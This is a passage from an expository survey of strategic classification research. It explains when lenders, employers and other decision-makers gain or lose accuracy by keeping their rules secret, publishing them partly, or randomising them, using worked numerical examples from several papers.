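The best secret rule can be less accurate than the best public one, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Suppose half of all applicants guess the cut-off 0.1 too low and the other half 0.1 too high, wherever the lender sets it. Even if the lender knows this exactly, no secret cut-off brings its error rate below about 24%, because no single cut-off works for both halves. A public cut-off of 2 still gives an error rate of zero.

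Ghalme and colleagues consider the optimistic firm more realistic than a lender that knows applicants' estimates. But a decision-maker may only need to know roughly how scattered the responses are. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, a decision-maker that expects people to respond to slightly wrong versions of the rule chooses a lower cut-off than one that expects perfect responses, so qualified people need to spend less to get accepted. The decision-maker can estimate people's costs and the spread of their errors by gathering information about individuals instead of experimenting with a live rule.

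The main recent evidence in favour of secrecy comes from *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025), in which the decision-maker picks a rule with applicants' beliefs in mind. In the paper's simulations on three datasets, applicants know six possible rules, each a small decision tree, and at first have no reason to think one more likely than another. They come forward one at a time and tell later applicants what decision they received, with 5% of the reports wrong. Before any reports came in, hiding the chosen tree matched or beat the best result from openly picking between two trees at random for each applicant, and it did much better on the credit-score and house-price data.

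The advantage didn't last. On the card-fraud data, accuracy fell within about 100 reports to the level of a public tree, which was below that of the open random choice. On the other two datasets, some trees were too alike for applicants ever to be certain which one was in use, but they learned enough to remove the benefit. Real applicants would probably take longer, since they don't have a list of six rules that includes the right one. They also might not share their results so freely, though projects like OpenSCHUFA show that some people will pool their data.

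Better-informed applicants reduce the decision-maker's accuracy in Geary and Gouk's simulations but improve it in those of Ghalme and colleagues. The results are compatible because Geary and Gouk's decision-maker chose a rule that works when applicants are unsure of it, while the optimistic firm in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations chose one that works when applicants are fully informed.

Hikri and Rosenfeld give another example of a mismatch, from simulations on US census data. They trained a rule for applicants who would know it exactly, then told applicants only a range for each weight. As the ranges widened, accuracy quickly fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Rules trained together with the ranges became more accurate as the permitted ranges grew, up to a point. A decision-maker therefore needs to decide whether to keep its rule partly or wholly secret before it chooses the rule.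 *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* proves that secrecy can also multiply a decision-maker's mistakes over time if it makes decisions repeatedly.

This dependence on timing also matters for laws that require disclosure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a legal article that argues for such laws, cites Ghalme and colleagues as evidence that transparency can improve accuracy. Their result supports publishing a rule designed to stay accurate when applicants know it, but gives much less support to publishing whatever rule a lender already uses. In the one-feature example, a lender makes no mistakes when its cut-off of 0 is secret and applicants guess too low. If a court ordered the lender to publish that cut-off, it would misjudge 47.7% of applicants until it raised the cut-off to 2.

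## When secrecy deters gaming and when it deters improvement

In Ghalme and colleagues' model, applicants can only game the rule, so secrecy changes who gets a loan but not who can repay one. Most real rules also reward changes that make people better qualified. Secrecy can therefore make people more or less qualified, depending on whether it discourages gaming or improvement more.

### The argument for secret weights

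Suppose a lender's score includes available credit, which borrowers can raise by opening cards they never use. If nobody knows that available credit counts, nobody opens cards to raise their score, and the feature keeps predicting repayment as well as it did in the lender's past data. Publishing its weight would give borrowers a reason to open cards.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces a version of this argument to Jeremy Bentham, who said in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. The paper also describes the *U.S. News* law school rankings, which published the weight of each indicator, such as 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' job placement. Some schools cut full-time student numbers to raise their median test scores, and some created make-work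 jobs for their own graduates.

Bentham expected secrecy to do more than prevent cramming. He thought it would get candidates to learn subjects they would otherwise have skipped.

### Balancing effort between two tasks

Ederer and colleagues model Bentham's idea with an employer that pays a worker for two tasks. Each worker finds one task easier, and only the worker knows which. With effort e on the easier task and h on the harder one, the worker's cost is ½(e + λh)², where λ is at least 1. The employer values the two efforts at (δ × the smaller + the larger) ÷ (δ + 1), so a larger δ means the employer cares more about balance. The employer sees only a noisy measure of performance on each task, not the effort itself, and pays a weighted sum of the two measures.

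If the employer publishes equal weights, effort on either task earns the same, so the worker does only the easier one. Ederer and colleagues call this gaming, although both tasks are useful. Paying λ times as much for the harder task would remove the temptation, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Ederer and colleagues prove that letting workers choose from a menu of published weighted sums can't get both kinds of worker to do both tasks either. A scheme that gets one kind to do both tasks pays more for the task that the other kind finds easier, so the other kind chooses it too.

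The alternative is to leave the weights uncertain. The employer announces that a coin toss will decide which task gets the full weight β, and that the other will get only kβ, with k between −1 and 1. Anyone who does only one task now risks having picked the one that pays badly, and a risk-averse worker insures against this by putting some effort into the other. If the worker does both tasks, the efforts satisfy

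e + λh = β(1 + k) ÷ (λ + 1)

e − h = ln[(λ − k) ÷ (1 − λk)] ÷ [rβ(1 − k)],

where r measures the worker's risk aversion. The gap between the two efforts shrinks if the worker is more risk-averse, or if k is smaller, so that more depends on the coin.

The table applies these formulas to a worker who finds one task 25% harder than the other (λ = 1.25), with β = 1 and k = 0, so only one task will count. The total cost of effort is the same in every row. The figures are additional calculations.

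| Weights | Risk aversion (r) | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 0.44 on each task | Any | 0.44 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Coin toss | 4 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Risk-averse workers dislike uncertain pay, so the employer has to offer them higher wages to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published weighting does better than the coin toss if any of these conditions holds:

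- the employer knows which task each worker finds easier
- workers find both tasks equally easy, and the errors in the two performance measures are not perfectly correlated
- workers are not risk-averse enough to do both tasks
- δ is no larger than λ, so the employer's desire for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference for one task.

The coin toss is better for the employer if the employer values balance highly enough and workers have only a slight preference between the tasks. It is also better if workers are very risk-averse and the performance measures are precise, or if the errors in those measures are tiny or almost perfectly correlated. In these limiting cases, the employer does nearly as well as if it knew which task each worker found easier.

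The comparison covers only published rules that are weighted sums. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the employer could use any formula, some published formula would beat the coin toss, because it would give workers the same incentives without the risk. They exclude such formulas because they consider them too complicated to describe and understand. But some simple published rules also reward balance, such as a score based on the lower of two marks.

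A lender's situation differs from this employer's in other ways. The worker has a reason to hedge because they know both possible weightings and the odds of each, but a borrower who has heard only about payment history has no such reason. A lender also doesn't pay applicants to put up with uncertainty, so it may choose secrecy even if applicants lose more than the lender gains.

The biggest difference is that both tasks in the model are worth doing. If one task is faking, a lender doesn't want borrowers to split their effort between the two. If the lender published equal weights, a borrower who finds it easier to pay bills than to open dummy cards would only pay bills. With uncertain weights, the same borrower might also open a few cards in case they count.

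### Random decisions with published odds

Randomness can also deter faking when applicants know the exact odds. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of the applicants are qualified and at the upper level of a feature, and the other half are unqualified and at the lower level. Faking the upper level lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.5, and acceptance raises it by 1. If the decision-maker announces that it accepts only the upper level, the unqualified applicants all fake it, and half of the decisions are wrong.

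Suppose the decision-maker instead accepts everyone at the upper level and a random half of those at the lower level. Faking then raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which is no more than it costs, so nobody fakes. The decision-maker gets 75% of its decisions right.

Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the cost to qualified applicants of changing their features. For a single feature and a broad class of cost functions, they prove that a rule that gives nobody a reason to change their feature can achieve the highest possible efficiency. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance rises so gradually with the feature that applicants never gain more from raising it than the change costs them.

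The decision-maker has to keep its promise to use the random rule, but once nobody is faking, it could reject everyone at the lower level and make no mistakes. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the decision-maker can be even more accurate by breaking that promise. Applicants who expect this will go back to faking.

Secrecy would let the decision-maker promise to accept half of the applicants at the lower level but actually accept only those at the upper level. As long as applicants believed the promise, all its decisions would be right, compared with 75% under the best published odds. Braverman and Garg reject secrecy as impractical because information leaks.

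They propose making the feature itself noisier, for example by restricting what the decision-maker can see. If half of the people at the lower level appeared by chance to be at the upper level, a decision-maker that accepted everyone who appeared to be at the upper level would again be right 75% of the time. It would have no reason to depart from this rule, so it wouldn't need to promise to follow it.

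Noise can also make decisions fairer. In another of their examples, two groups are equally qualified, but faking is somewhat harder for one than for the other. The most accurate published cut-off makes more mistakes about the smaller group, whether faking is harder or easier for that group. Enough noise in the feature makes accuracy equal for both groups and, depending on how hard faking is for each, can also raise overall accuracy.

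### The price of transparency

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, express what a decision-maker loses by publishing as a ratio:

price of transparency = error when the rule is public ÷ error when the rule is secret.

In this model, the decision-maker sorts people into a fixed number of grades. The decision-maker's error is the average squared difference between people's grades and their true quality. People want to look better than they are, by amounts that vary from person to person. The decision-maker knows how these amounts are distributed and corrects for them as well as it can.

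Suppose how much people want to exaggerate varies as much as true quality does and is unrelated to it. The paper's formula then gives a price of about 1.5 with two grades, 3.1 with four and 8.7 with eight (additional calculations). The price rises because finer grades make the secret rule much more precise but can't remove the uncertainty that exaggeration adds to the public rule.

These prices are high partly by assumption. Akyol and colleagues calculate the secret rule's error as if everyone reported truthfully, so secrecy ends all gaming by definition and the price can never fall below 1. The price of opacity takes account of applicants' guesses and can be positive or negative. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya in which disclosing standard rules reduced their predictive performance by 23% on average.

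### When a firm gains by publishing

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) finds that a firm can gain by publishing its decision rule under a broad set of conditions, even when applicants can game it. In the paper's model of hiring, one feature causes productivity, and another is only correlated with it and can be faked. In some cases, publishing the rule also makes it more accurate. These results can hold when the secret rule gets most of its accuracy from the fakeable feature and that feature takes almost no effort to change.

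A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An employer has 100 able applicants and 100 less able ones. It gains 1 from each able applicant it hires and loses 2 from each less able one. The employer has noticed that 80 of the able applicants and 20 of the others have a profile on a certain programming site. A training course makes anyone who takes it worth 0.3 more to the employer. The effort of taking the course is equivalent to a loss of 0.5 for able applicants and 1.2 for the others, and the job is worth 1 to everyone.

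If the employer keeps its criteria secret, it hires the 100 people with profiles and gains 80 − 40 = 40. It would also hire anyone who took the course, since only able people would find the course worthwhile. But able applicants don't know that profiles matter. They know only that 80% of people like them get the job. The course would raise their chance by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 to them, but the course costs 0.5, so nobody takes it.

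If the employer publishes its criteria, everyone without a profile can create one in minutes, so profiles no longer separate the two groups. Hiring everybody would lose money, so the employer has to rely on the course. Able applicants now take it because they can't get the job otherwise, and the others still don't find it worthwhile. The employer hires only the 100 able applicants, each worth 1.3, and gains 130.

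The employer gains from publishing because the course is worth its cost to able applicants but not to others. If the course cost the less able applicants only 0.9, they would take it too whenever it guaranteed the job, and the employer would do better to keep profiles secret. Publishing would also gain the employer nothing if able applicants had only a 40% chance of being hired under secrecy, because they would then take the course anyway.

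When the employer in the example publishes its decision rule, able applicants' expected gain falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and other applicants' falls from 0.2 to 0. Wang and colleagues likewise find that transparency doesn't always benefit applicants. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, their study didn't address other reasons firms have for secrecy, such as privacy and competition.

### Features that cause the outcome

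In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, secrecy can change whether a student studies or cheats. Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's test and homework marks by 1 point each. An hour spent preparing to cheat on the test raises the test mark by 1.5 points, and an hour spent looking up homework answers raises the homework mark by 1.5 points. If the test and homework weights add up to 1, an hour of studying adds 1 point to the final grade, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5 times the weight of the mark it raises. The student therefore studies if the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

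A teacher who wants the test to count for 80% could benefit from hiding the weights. If the teacher publishes that weight, cheating earns 1.2 points an hour and the student cheats. If the teacher hides it and the student expects equal weights, the student studies. But a teacher who uses equal weights would lose by hiding them from a student who suspects the test counts for 80%.

Secrecy can't help if the student wouldn't study under any published weights. For example, if each shortcut earned 3 points an hour, the student could get the same marks from 40 minutes of shortcuts as from an hour of studying, whatever the weights were.

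When effort improves outcomes, the decision-maker may want as many people as possible to know the rule. Shavit and colleagues give the example of car insurers that charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. If the course makes people safer, those who take it only for the discount also have fewer accidents, and the insurer's prices still match its costs. In the model, a share p of people respond to the rule and the rest change nothing, so the average outcome improves by p times the improvement among those who respond. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest that in some settings decision-makers should publish the rule and also actively inform people about it.

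The same arithmetic supports secrecy when responding to the rule makes people worse. In another of their examples, a motorcycle licence lowers a driver's expected accident costs by 1 unit, because riders know how other riders will react. But learning to ride also makes people more reckless, which the insurer can't observe and which adds 2 units. If the insurer published the correct weight on licences, each driver who responded would become 1 unit worse. A discount for car owners would make each driver who responded 2 units better, because people drive a new car more carefully, even though owning a car doesn't itself prevent accidents. The earlier guarantee that publishing the true weights never lowers true quality therefore holds only if the rule includes every feature that matters.

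Secrecy also makes such effects harder to discover. The experiments that Shavit and colleagues propose work only if applicants respond to the rules being tried. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) presents a method with the same requirement, which a college could use to estimate which features cause good grades and then choose the admissions rule that leads to the highest expected grades. A lender whose applicants know nothing about its rule can't use either method to find out which features are worth rewarding.

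Applicants may also be unsure what their effort will achieve, because they don't know how changing one feature affects others. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata, Sen and Ziani) studies both this uncertainty and uncertainty about the rule. Both lead applicants to favour features with large, predictable effects.

Publishing the weights removes uncertainty about the rule, but not about whether an attempt to improve will succeed. Suppose a loan is worth 0.7 to an applicant who is just short of approval. Opening dummy cards costs 0.4 and is sure to raise available credit enough. A budgeting course costs 0.3 and has a 60% chance of improving payment history enough. If the rule is public, the cards bring a net gain of 0.3 and the course an expected gain of 0.12, so the applicant opens cards. If the rule is secret and the applicant thinks there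 is only a 50% chance that available credit counts, the cards bring an expected loss of 0.05, so the applicant takes the course.

### An example with one causal and one fakeable feature

Suppose a lender weights payment history at 0.6 and available credit at 0.8. Each unit of payment history raises an applicant's true quality by 1. Available credit predicted repayment well in past data but has no effect on true quality. Card fees use up money that could pay bills, so raising payment history by a and available credit by b costs ½(a² + b² + ab). Applicants can also lower either feature, by paying bills late or by closing cards to save on fees.

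If applicants believe that the weights are p on payment history and c on available credit, they raise payment history by

a = 4/3 × (p − ½c),

and their true quality rises by the same amount. Under the published rule, it rises by 4/3 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.27. The table shows what happens with other beliefs. An applicant's net gain is the actual rise in score minus the cost.

| What applicants believe | p | c | Change in true quality | Applicant's net gain |
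|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published rule | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.27 | 0.35 |
| Only payment history counts | 0.6 | 0 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
| Both count equally and a lot | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.47 | 0.33 |
| Both count equally but little | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.13 | 0.16 |
| Only available credit counts | 0 | 0.8 | −0.53 | 0.11 |

Hiding the weights raises true quality if p − ½c is more than 0.2, which is its value under the published rule. Underrating available credit by 0.2 raises true quality as much as overrating payment history by 0.1. Secrecy lowers true quality if applicants have heard more about cards than about paying bills, or if they think nothing they do will matter much.

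Applicants are worse off in every row where the rule is secret than they are under the published rule, even in the two rows where their true quality rises more. Those who believe that only payment history counts improve the most, but they close cards that were earning them points and end up with a net loss.

The benefit of hiding the weight on available credit also depends on applicants using the same money for both kinds of effort. If the cost of each kind did not depend on the other, applicants would raise payment history by exactly p, whatever they believed about the weight on available credit. Hiding that weight would then prevent wasted effort on cards without making anyone better able to repay.

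The lender could also publish a different rule, with a weight of 1 on payment history and none on available credit. True quality would rise by 1.33, more than in any row of the table, and applicants would net 0.67. But the lender could no longer use available credit to assess people who haven't manipulated it, such as long-standing customers whose high limits reflect years of reliable repayment. Secrecy is therefore most useful to a lender that can't predict repayment well without a feature that applicants can fake.

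## Revealing part of the rule

A lender that relies on a feature people can fake can publish part of its rule, rather than every weight or nothing. FICO's list of five categories is a *partial release*, which is true but incomplete information about a rule. A partial release contains no errors, unlike the noisy signals that Avasarala and colleagues study, which can widen or narrow gaps between groups. It can still mislead applicants, because they have to guess the missing part.

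Researchers have built two main models of a decision-maker that chooses what to reveal about its rule to make its decisions more accurate. Applicants act on the rules they think likely in one model and prepare for the worst case in the other.

### Naming a set of possible rules

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), a decision-maker has already chosen a classifier. Applicants don't know which one, but they share a prior belief that assigns a probability to each possible rule. Job seekers, for example, might form such a belief from employer reviews on Glassdoor that describe how similar firms hire. The decision-maker then announces a set of rules that contains the real one. Applicants drop every rule outside the set and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. They then make whatever change gives them the highest chance of acceptance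 minus the cost of the change, and the model counts every such change as gaming.

Ordinary statements about a rule fit this form because each one excludes some possibilities. Suppose applicants think a lender uses one of four pairs of weights on payment history and savings. The table shows how three true statements would change their beliefs if the real weights were (0.8, 0.6).

| Possible weights | Prior belief | "Payment history counts most" | "We use both features" | "The weight on payment history is 0.8" |
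|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 20% | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 30% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 20% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone hears the same statement, whereas a lender that explains a refusal can tell each person something different.

### From 55% to 100% accuracy

In Cohen and colleagues' main example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and people who start at 1.9 or above are qualified. Applicants gain 1 from being accepted and lose 1 for each point they add to their score, so nobody will climb more than 1 point. The lender's cut-off is 2, the top of the scale and the best cut-off it could publish. If the lender publishes it, everyone who starts above 1 climbs to 2 and gets the loan. That includes the 45% of applicants who start between 1 and 1.9 and aren't qualified, so the lender's accuracy is 55%.

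Now suppose applicants are 90% sure that the cut-off is 1.8 and think there is a 10% chance that it is 2. The lender says only that it is one of the two. What people do depends on where they start:

- Below 0.9, they stay put, because reaching 1.8 would cost more than the 90% chance of a loan is worth.
- Between 0.9 and 1.8, they climb to 1.8. Going on to 2 would cost another 0.2 and add only 0.1 to their chance.
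- Between 1.8 and 1.9, they stay put, because reaching 2 would cost more than 0.1.
- Above 1.9, they climb to 2.

Only people who started above 1.9 get the loan, so every decision is right. But 45% of all applicants climb to 1.8, and the lender refuses them. They climb 0.45 points on average, expecting a net gain of 0.45, and lose 0.45 instead.

This would be unnecessary if the scale allowed higher scores, because the lender could then use the remedy of Hardt and colleagues and publish a cut-off of 2.9, which only qualified people would find worth reaching. The table compares the three policies, and the costs in it are additional calculations.

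| Policy | Accuracy | Average cost to qualified applicants | Unqualified applicants who climb | Their average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 2, published | 55% | 0.05 | 45% of all applicants, all accepted | 0.45 |
| Cut-off of 2, announced as "1.8 or 2" | 100% | 0.05 | 45% of all applicants, all refused | −0.45 |
| Cut-off of 2.9, published | 100% | 0.95 | None | 0 |

Uncertainty can therefore replace a stricter cut-off. Qualified people then spend much less effort, but many unqualified people waste effort on attempts that are bound to fail.

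The result is sensitive to what applicants believe. If they were 79% sure of 1.8 instead of 90%, everyone above 1 would go straight for 2 and accuracy would fall back to 55%. The lender therefore has to know applicants' beliefs, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic.

Strictly speaking, the lender in this example reveals nothing, since applicants already thought the cut-off was 1.8 or 2. Cohen and colleagues also construct a case in which only a partial release works. Half of the applicants score 0 and are unqualified, and half score 0.4 and are qualified. Applicants think the cut-off is 0.1 (20% probability), 0.5 (10%) or 0.7 (70%), but it is really 0.5. If the lender publishes the cut-off, everyone raises their score to 0.5. If the lender says nothing, everyone raises their score to 0.7, where they are certain to be accepted. The lender accepts everybody in both cases,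 so half of its decisions are wrong.

If the lender announces that the cut-off is either 0.1 or 0.5, applicants think 0.1 is twice as likely as 0.5. Unqualified people stop at 0.1, expecting a two-thirds chance of a loan, and fail because the real cut-off is 0.5. Qualified people are already past 0.1, so they move the short distance to 0.5 and pass, and the lender makes no mistakes.

Releasing only part of a given rule never gets anyone accepted who would have failed under full disclosure, for the same reason that complete secrecy doesn't. Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure minimizes the share of qualified people who are refused, if the cut-off is at least as high as the true standard. Any gain in accuracy from partial release comes from unqualified people who fall short of the cut-off or don't try to reach it.

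### Working out what to reveal

Choosing the best response can be very hard for applicants, who must decide which combination of possible rules to satisfy. Suppose they had a tool that instantly found the easiest way to satisfy any combination. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, applicants would still need to use it a number of times that grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of possible rules. With 20 rules, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them. The task is much easier if every rule is a weighted sum of a few features. Twenty such rules divide a chart of two features into at most 211 regions, and an applicant only has to find the point in each that takes the least effort to reach.

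Choosing which possible rules to announce is NP-hard for the lender, even if every possible rule is a cut-off on a single score. Suppose people above 0 are qualified, the real cut-off is 2/3, and applicants think there is a 50% chance that it is. They spread the other 50% over decoys, which are cut-offs above 100 that nobody near the real one could reach. Each decoy the lender leaves in its announced set makes applicants less sure of the real cut-off. People raise their score to 2/3 only if the distance they must move is smaller than the probability they assign to that cut-off. The lender therefore wants that probability to be exactly 2/3, because a higher one attracts unqualified people and a lower one deters qualified people. This requires finding decoys whose prior probabilities add up to exactly 1/4, and finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total is a classic NP-hard problem.

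The problem can be solved efficiently if applicants think all the possible cut-offs are equally likely. For a list of n cut-offs, Cohen and colleagues give a method whose running time grows with n³, and for a continuous range they give a formula. If the lender announces a range at least 1 point wide, nobody moves, because each step costs at least as much as it adds to the chance of acceptance. If the range is narrower, everyone within 1 point of its top moves up to the top. The lender should therefore put the top of the range as close as it can to 1 point above the true standard.

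Suppose people above 0.5 are qualified, the real cut-off is 1.2, and applicants think it could be anywhere from 1 to 1.8. The lender announces that it is between 1 and 1.5. Everyone who started above 0.5 then climbs to 1.5 and passes. Publishing 1.2 would also have let in people who started between 0.2 and 0.5. Nobody tries and fails, but people who started below 1.2 climb 0.3 further than they needed to. Setting the cut-off at 1.5 and publishing it would have had the same result.

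### Preparing for every rule in the set

In Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, cautious applicants change their features only if the result would satisfy every rule in the announced set, so nobody can lure them into a failed attempt.

The *area of positivity*, as Hikri and Rosenfeld call it, consists of the features that every rule in the set would accept. Each added rule is another condition to meet, so it can shrink the area but never enlarge it. More uncertainty therefore means fewer people can reach the area. As with complete secrecy, this improves accuracy only if most of the people who lose out are unqualified.

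Uncertainty about the cut-off alone adds little, because applicants prepare for the strictest possible one. Suppose the pass mark is 1 and people will raise their scores by up to 2 points. If they know the mark, everyone who starts above −1 passes. If the lender says it is between 1 and 1.5, everyone who starts above −0.5 passes, just as if they knew the mark but would raise their scores by only 1.5 points. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that an uncertain cut-off always has the same effect as making features harder to change. With two features, the line between people who end up accepted and everyone else moves but stays straight, so the lender can't do better than the best straight line would have done if nobody had responded.

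Uncertainty about the weights can bend that line. Suppose the firm that will hold a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms wants all-rounders. In this invented example, a third of candidates are all-rounders with skills of (1, 1), a third are specialists at (2, 0), and a third are specialists at (0, 2). No published weighted sum can pick out the all-rounders, because their score is always the average of the two specialists' scores, so at least one kind of specialist scores as high as they do. The firm can therefore classify at most two thirds of candidates correctly.

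Suppose the firm announces a pass mark of 2.5 without saying which topic it will test. Effort equals the straight-line distance a candidate moves, and the job is worth 2.3 units of effort. To be sure of passing, candidates have to reach (2.5, 2.5), which takes all-rounders 2.12 units of effort and specialists 2.55. Only the all-rounders prepare, and the firm gets every decision right.

Hikri and Rosenfeld tested this effect on artificial data with two features, labelled so that no straight line could separate qualified people from unqualified ones. They simulated the applicants' responses.

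| Rule | Accuracy after applicants respond |
|---|---|
| Non-strategic rule, which ignores responses | 62.9% |
| Standard strategic rule, fully published | 88.4% |
| Real rule announced with one other | 94.5% |
| Real rule announced with two others | 99.2% |

Unqualified people gamed the non-strategic rule. The standard strategic rule used a stricter line to keep them out, but this also excluded qualified people. The real rule in the set of three was the same as the non-strategic one, so adding two rules that the decision-maker never used raised that rule's accuracy from 62.9% to 99.2%. However, the researchers built the data from three straight lines, so the experiment shows that such a gain is possible but doesn't measure how common such populations are.

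Their simulation used US census records from Alabama to predict who has a job. A regulator limited how wide a range the decision-maker could announce for each weight. When the limit was very tight, learning the rule and the ranges together was no better than learning the rule first and adding ranges afterwards. Under looser limits it did better, but its accuracy levelled off because the learned ranges stopped widening before they reached the limit, which means the decision-maker did best with less uncertainty than the regulator allowed. The features included age, marital status and citizenship, which few people could change to get a job, so the simulation is better evidence about the method than about real job seekers.

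### What qualified applicants pay

Hikri and Rosenfeld adapt social burden to this setting by defining it as the average effort qualified people need to satisfy every rule in the set. If the real rule stays the same, adding rules to the set never lowers the burden. In the interview example, all-rounders would spend 1.5 units of effort if the firm published that it would test algorithms. When they don't know the topic, they spend 2.12, part of it on a topic the firm won't test.

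However, a firm that can use uncertainty may choose a different rule. Suppose it has to publish a single weighted sum and wants to keep out both kinds of specialist. It then has to set the pass mark high enough that reaching it would be a burden of at least 2.3 for every specialist. All-rounders score no higher than the better-placed specialists, so they also face a burden of at least 2.3 and don't apply. With the uncertain interview, their burden falls to 2.12 and they are hired.

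The simulations show both effects. In data drawn from bell curves, the burden first fell and then rose moderately as the set of rules grew. The researchers had given the unqualified group an especially wide spread so that uncertainty would matter more. In the employment data, the burden was usually much lower when the decision-maker learned its rule and ranges together than when it added the ranges afterwards. The most accurate rules had a fairly low burden, but rules with similar accuracy often differed widely in burden, so a regulator that cares about burden would have to measure it directly.

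### How much depends on applicants' attitude to risk

Each model's main gain disappears if its applicants behave like those in the other model. If the lender told cautious applicants that the cut-off was either 1.8 or 2, they would ignore 1.8 and prepare for 2. Everyone who started above 1 would pass, and accuracy would be 55%, the same as under full disclosure.

In the interview example, suppose candidates think each topic is equally likely to be tested and are willing to take a risk. Specialists can improve their stronger skill by 0.5 for a 50% chance of a job worth 2.3, an expected net gain of 0.65. They all do so, and the firm hires those who are strong in the topic it tests. It then classifies only two thirds of candidates correctly, an accuracy it could have achieved with a published rule.

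Some real applicants would probably gamble and others wouldn't. Someone who can apply to ten lenders can take more risk than someone with one chance at a job. Cohen and colleagues' model requires the decision-maker to know applicants' beliefs, while in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model the decision-maker needs no probabilities but has to be sure that applicants won't gamble.

Both models cover a single round of decisions. In Geary and Gouk's simulations, applicants who pooled their results removed the benefit of partial release as well as that of complete secrecy. Hikri and Rosenfeld's sets of possible rules also stopped helping once applicants could tell the rules apart. When gaming was easy, though, applicants couldn't do this just by watching other people's results and had to test the rule deliberately.

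Geary and Gouk avoid this problem by openly choosing at random between two rules, so past decisions don't help anyone predict which rule the next person will face. At the gaming costs where it helped most, this raised accuracy over the best single published rule by 13, 8 and 15 percentage points on their three datasets. The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different decisions.

### Limits on what a decision-maker may hide

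Without limits, the decision-maker in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model could announce a set containing the real rule and its opposite. The announcement would be true, but nobody could satisfy both rules, so cautious applicants would do nothing, as under complete secrecy. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore propose that a regulator set limits and let the decision-maker choose within them. The regulator could cap the number of rules in the set, cap the range for each weight, or require every rule to resemble the real one.

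Their own method uses a mild version of the last requirement, called *weak agreement*. A possible rule meets it if multiplying each of its weights by the matching weight in the real rule and adding up the results gives a positive number. A lender with real weights of (0.8, 0.6) could include (0, 1) in the set, because the total is 0.6, but not (0.5, −0.9), because the total is −0.14. The requirement is meant to ensure that people who work towards any rule in the set also raise their real score.

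*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that decision-makers shouldn't be free to choose what they disclose, because they weigh their private interests instead of society's. It proposes different disclosures for applicants, competitors and the public. Decision-makers would first publish error rates and outcomes for different groups, since this information doesn't help anyone game the rule. If the errors were mostly in one direction, or if groups fared very differently, the decision-maker would have to justify the pattern or disclose more.

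This test would miss the wasted effort in Cohen and colleagues' example. A lender that announces "1.8 or 2" classifies every applicant correctly, so its error rates would not prompt further scrutiny, even though 45% of applicants have wasted their effort. To detect this, a regulator would also have to count people who changed their features and still failed.

### True statements and false beliefs

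That lender never says anything false, but it avoids all mistakes only because applicants are 90% sure of the wrong cut-off. Cohen and colleagues write that a decision-maker can "exploit the agent's prior" in this way. They don't discuss at length whether this is fair to applicants.

Part of the answer depends on where the belief comes from. Suppose nine lenders in ten use a cut-off of 1.8, and applicants can't tell which kind they are dealing with. Aiming for 1.8 usually works, and applicants who meet the tenth lender are unlucky. But the model doesn't require beliefs to match the facts. If every lender used 2, the belief would be a mistake that the lender could easily correct but chooses not to.

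In the lender's defence, everyone it refuses is unqualified, and qualified people have to do no more than they would if it published the cut-off. It also didn't create applicants' belief about the cut-off. That last point doesn't hold in the example with three possible cut-offs. There, the announcement raised applicants' estimate of the chance that the cut-off was 0.1 from 20% to 67%, although the lender knew that it was 0.5. Their estimate for the real cut-off rose too, from 10% to 33%, but the lender chose the announcement because it would lead unqualified people to stop at 0.1.

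Applicants in this model take the lender's announcement at face value. Cohen and colleagues show that an applicant who asked why the lender chose it could sometimes work out the real rule. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, people above 0.15 are qualified, and the cut-off is either 0.1 or 0.9. If the cut-off is 0.9, the lender classifies 85% of people correctly when it reveals this and 75% when it names both possible cut-offs (the paper gives 50% instead of 75%, which doesn't affect the conclusion). If the cut-off is 0.1, the lender classifies 85% correctly either way. A lender using 0.9 would therefore reveal it, so an applicant who hears both can infer that the cut-off is 0.1.

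Similar reasoning would reveal the real cut-off behind the announcement of "1.8 or 2". A cut-off of 1.8 would make the lender right about only half of applicants, so people who knew that the lender had chosen its cut-off for accuracy would conclude that it was 2. Few borrowers could do this without good advice, which gives people with advisers another advantage.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that groups may hold different beliefs, and even small differences can matter. Suppose one group is 90% sure that the cut-off is 1.8 and another is 95% sure. In the second group, people who start between 1.9 and 1.95 decide that climbing to 2 isn't worth it for an extra 5% chance. The lender then refuses half of that group's qualified applicants but accepts every qualified applicant in the first group.

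## Reasons for refusal and advice on what to change

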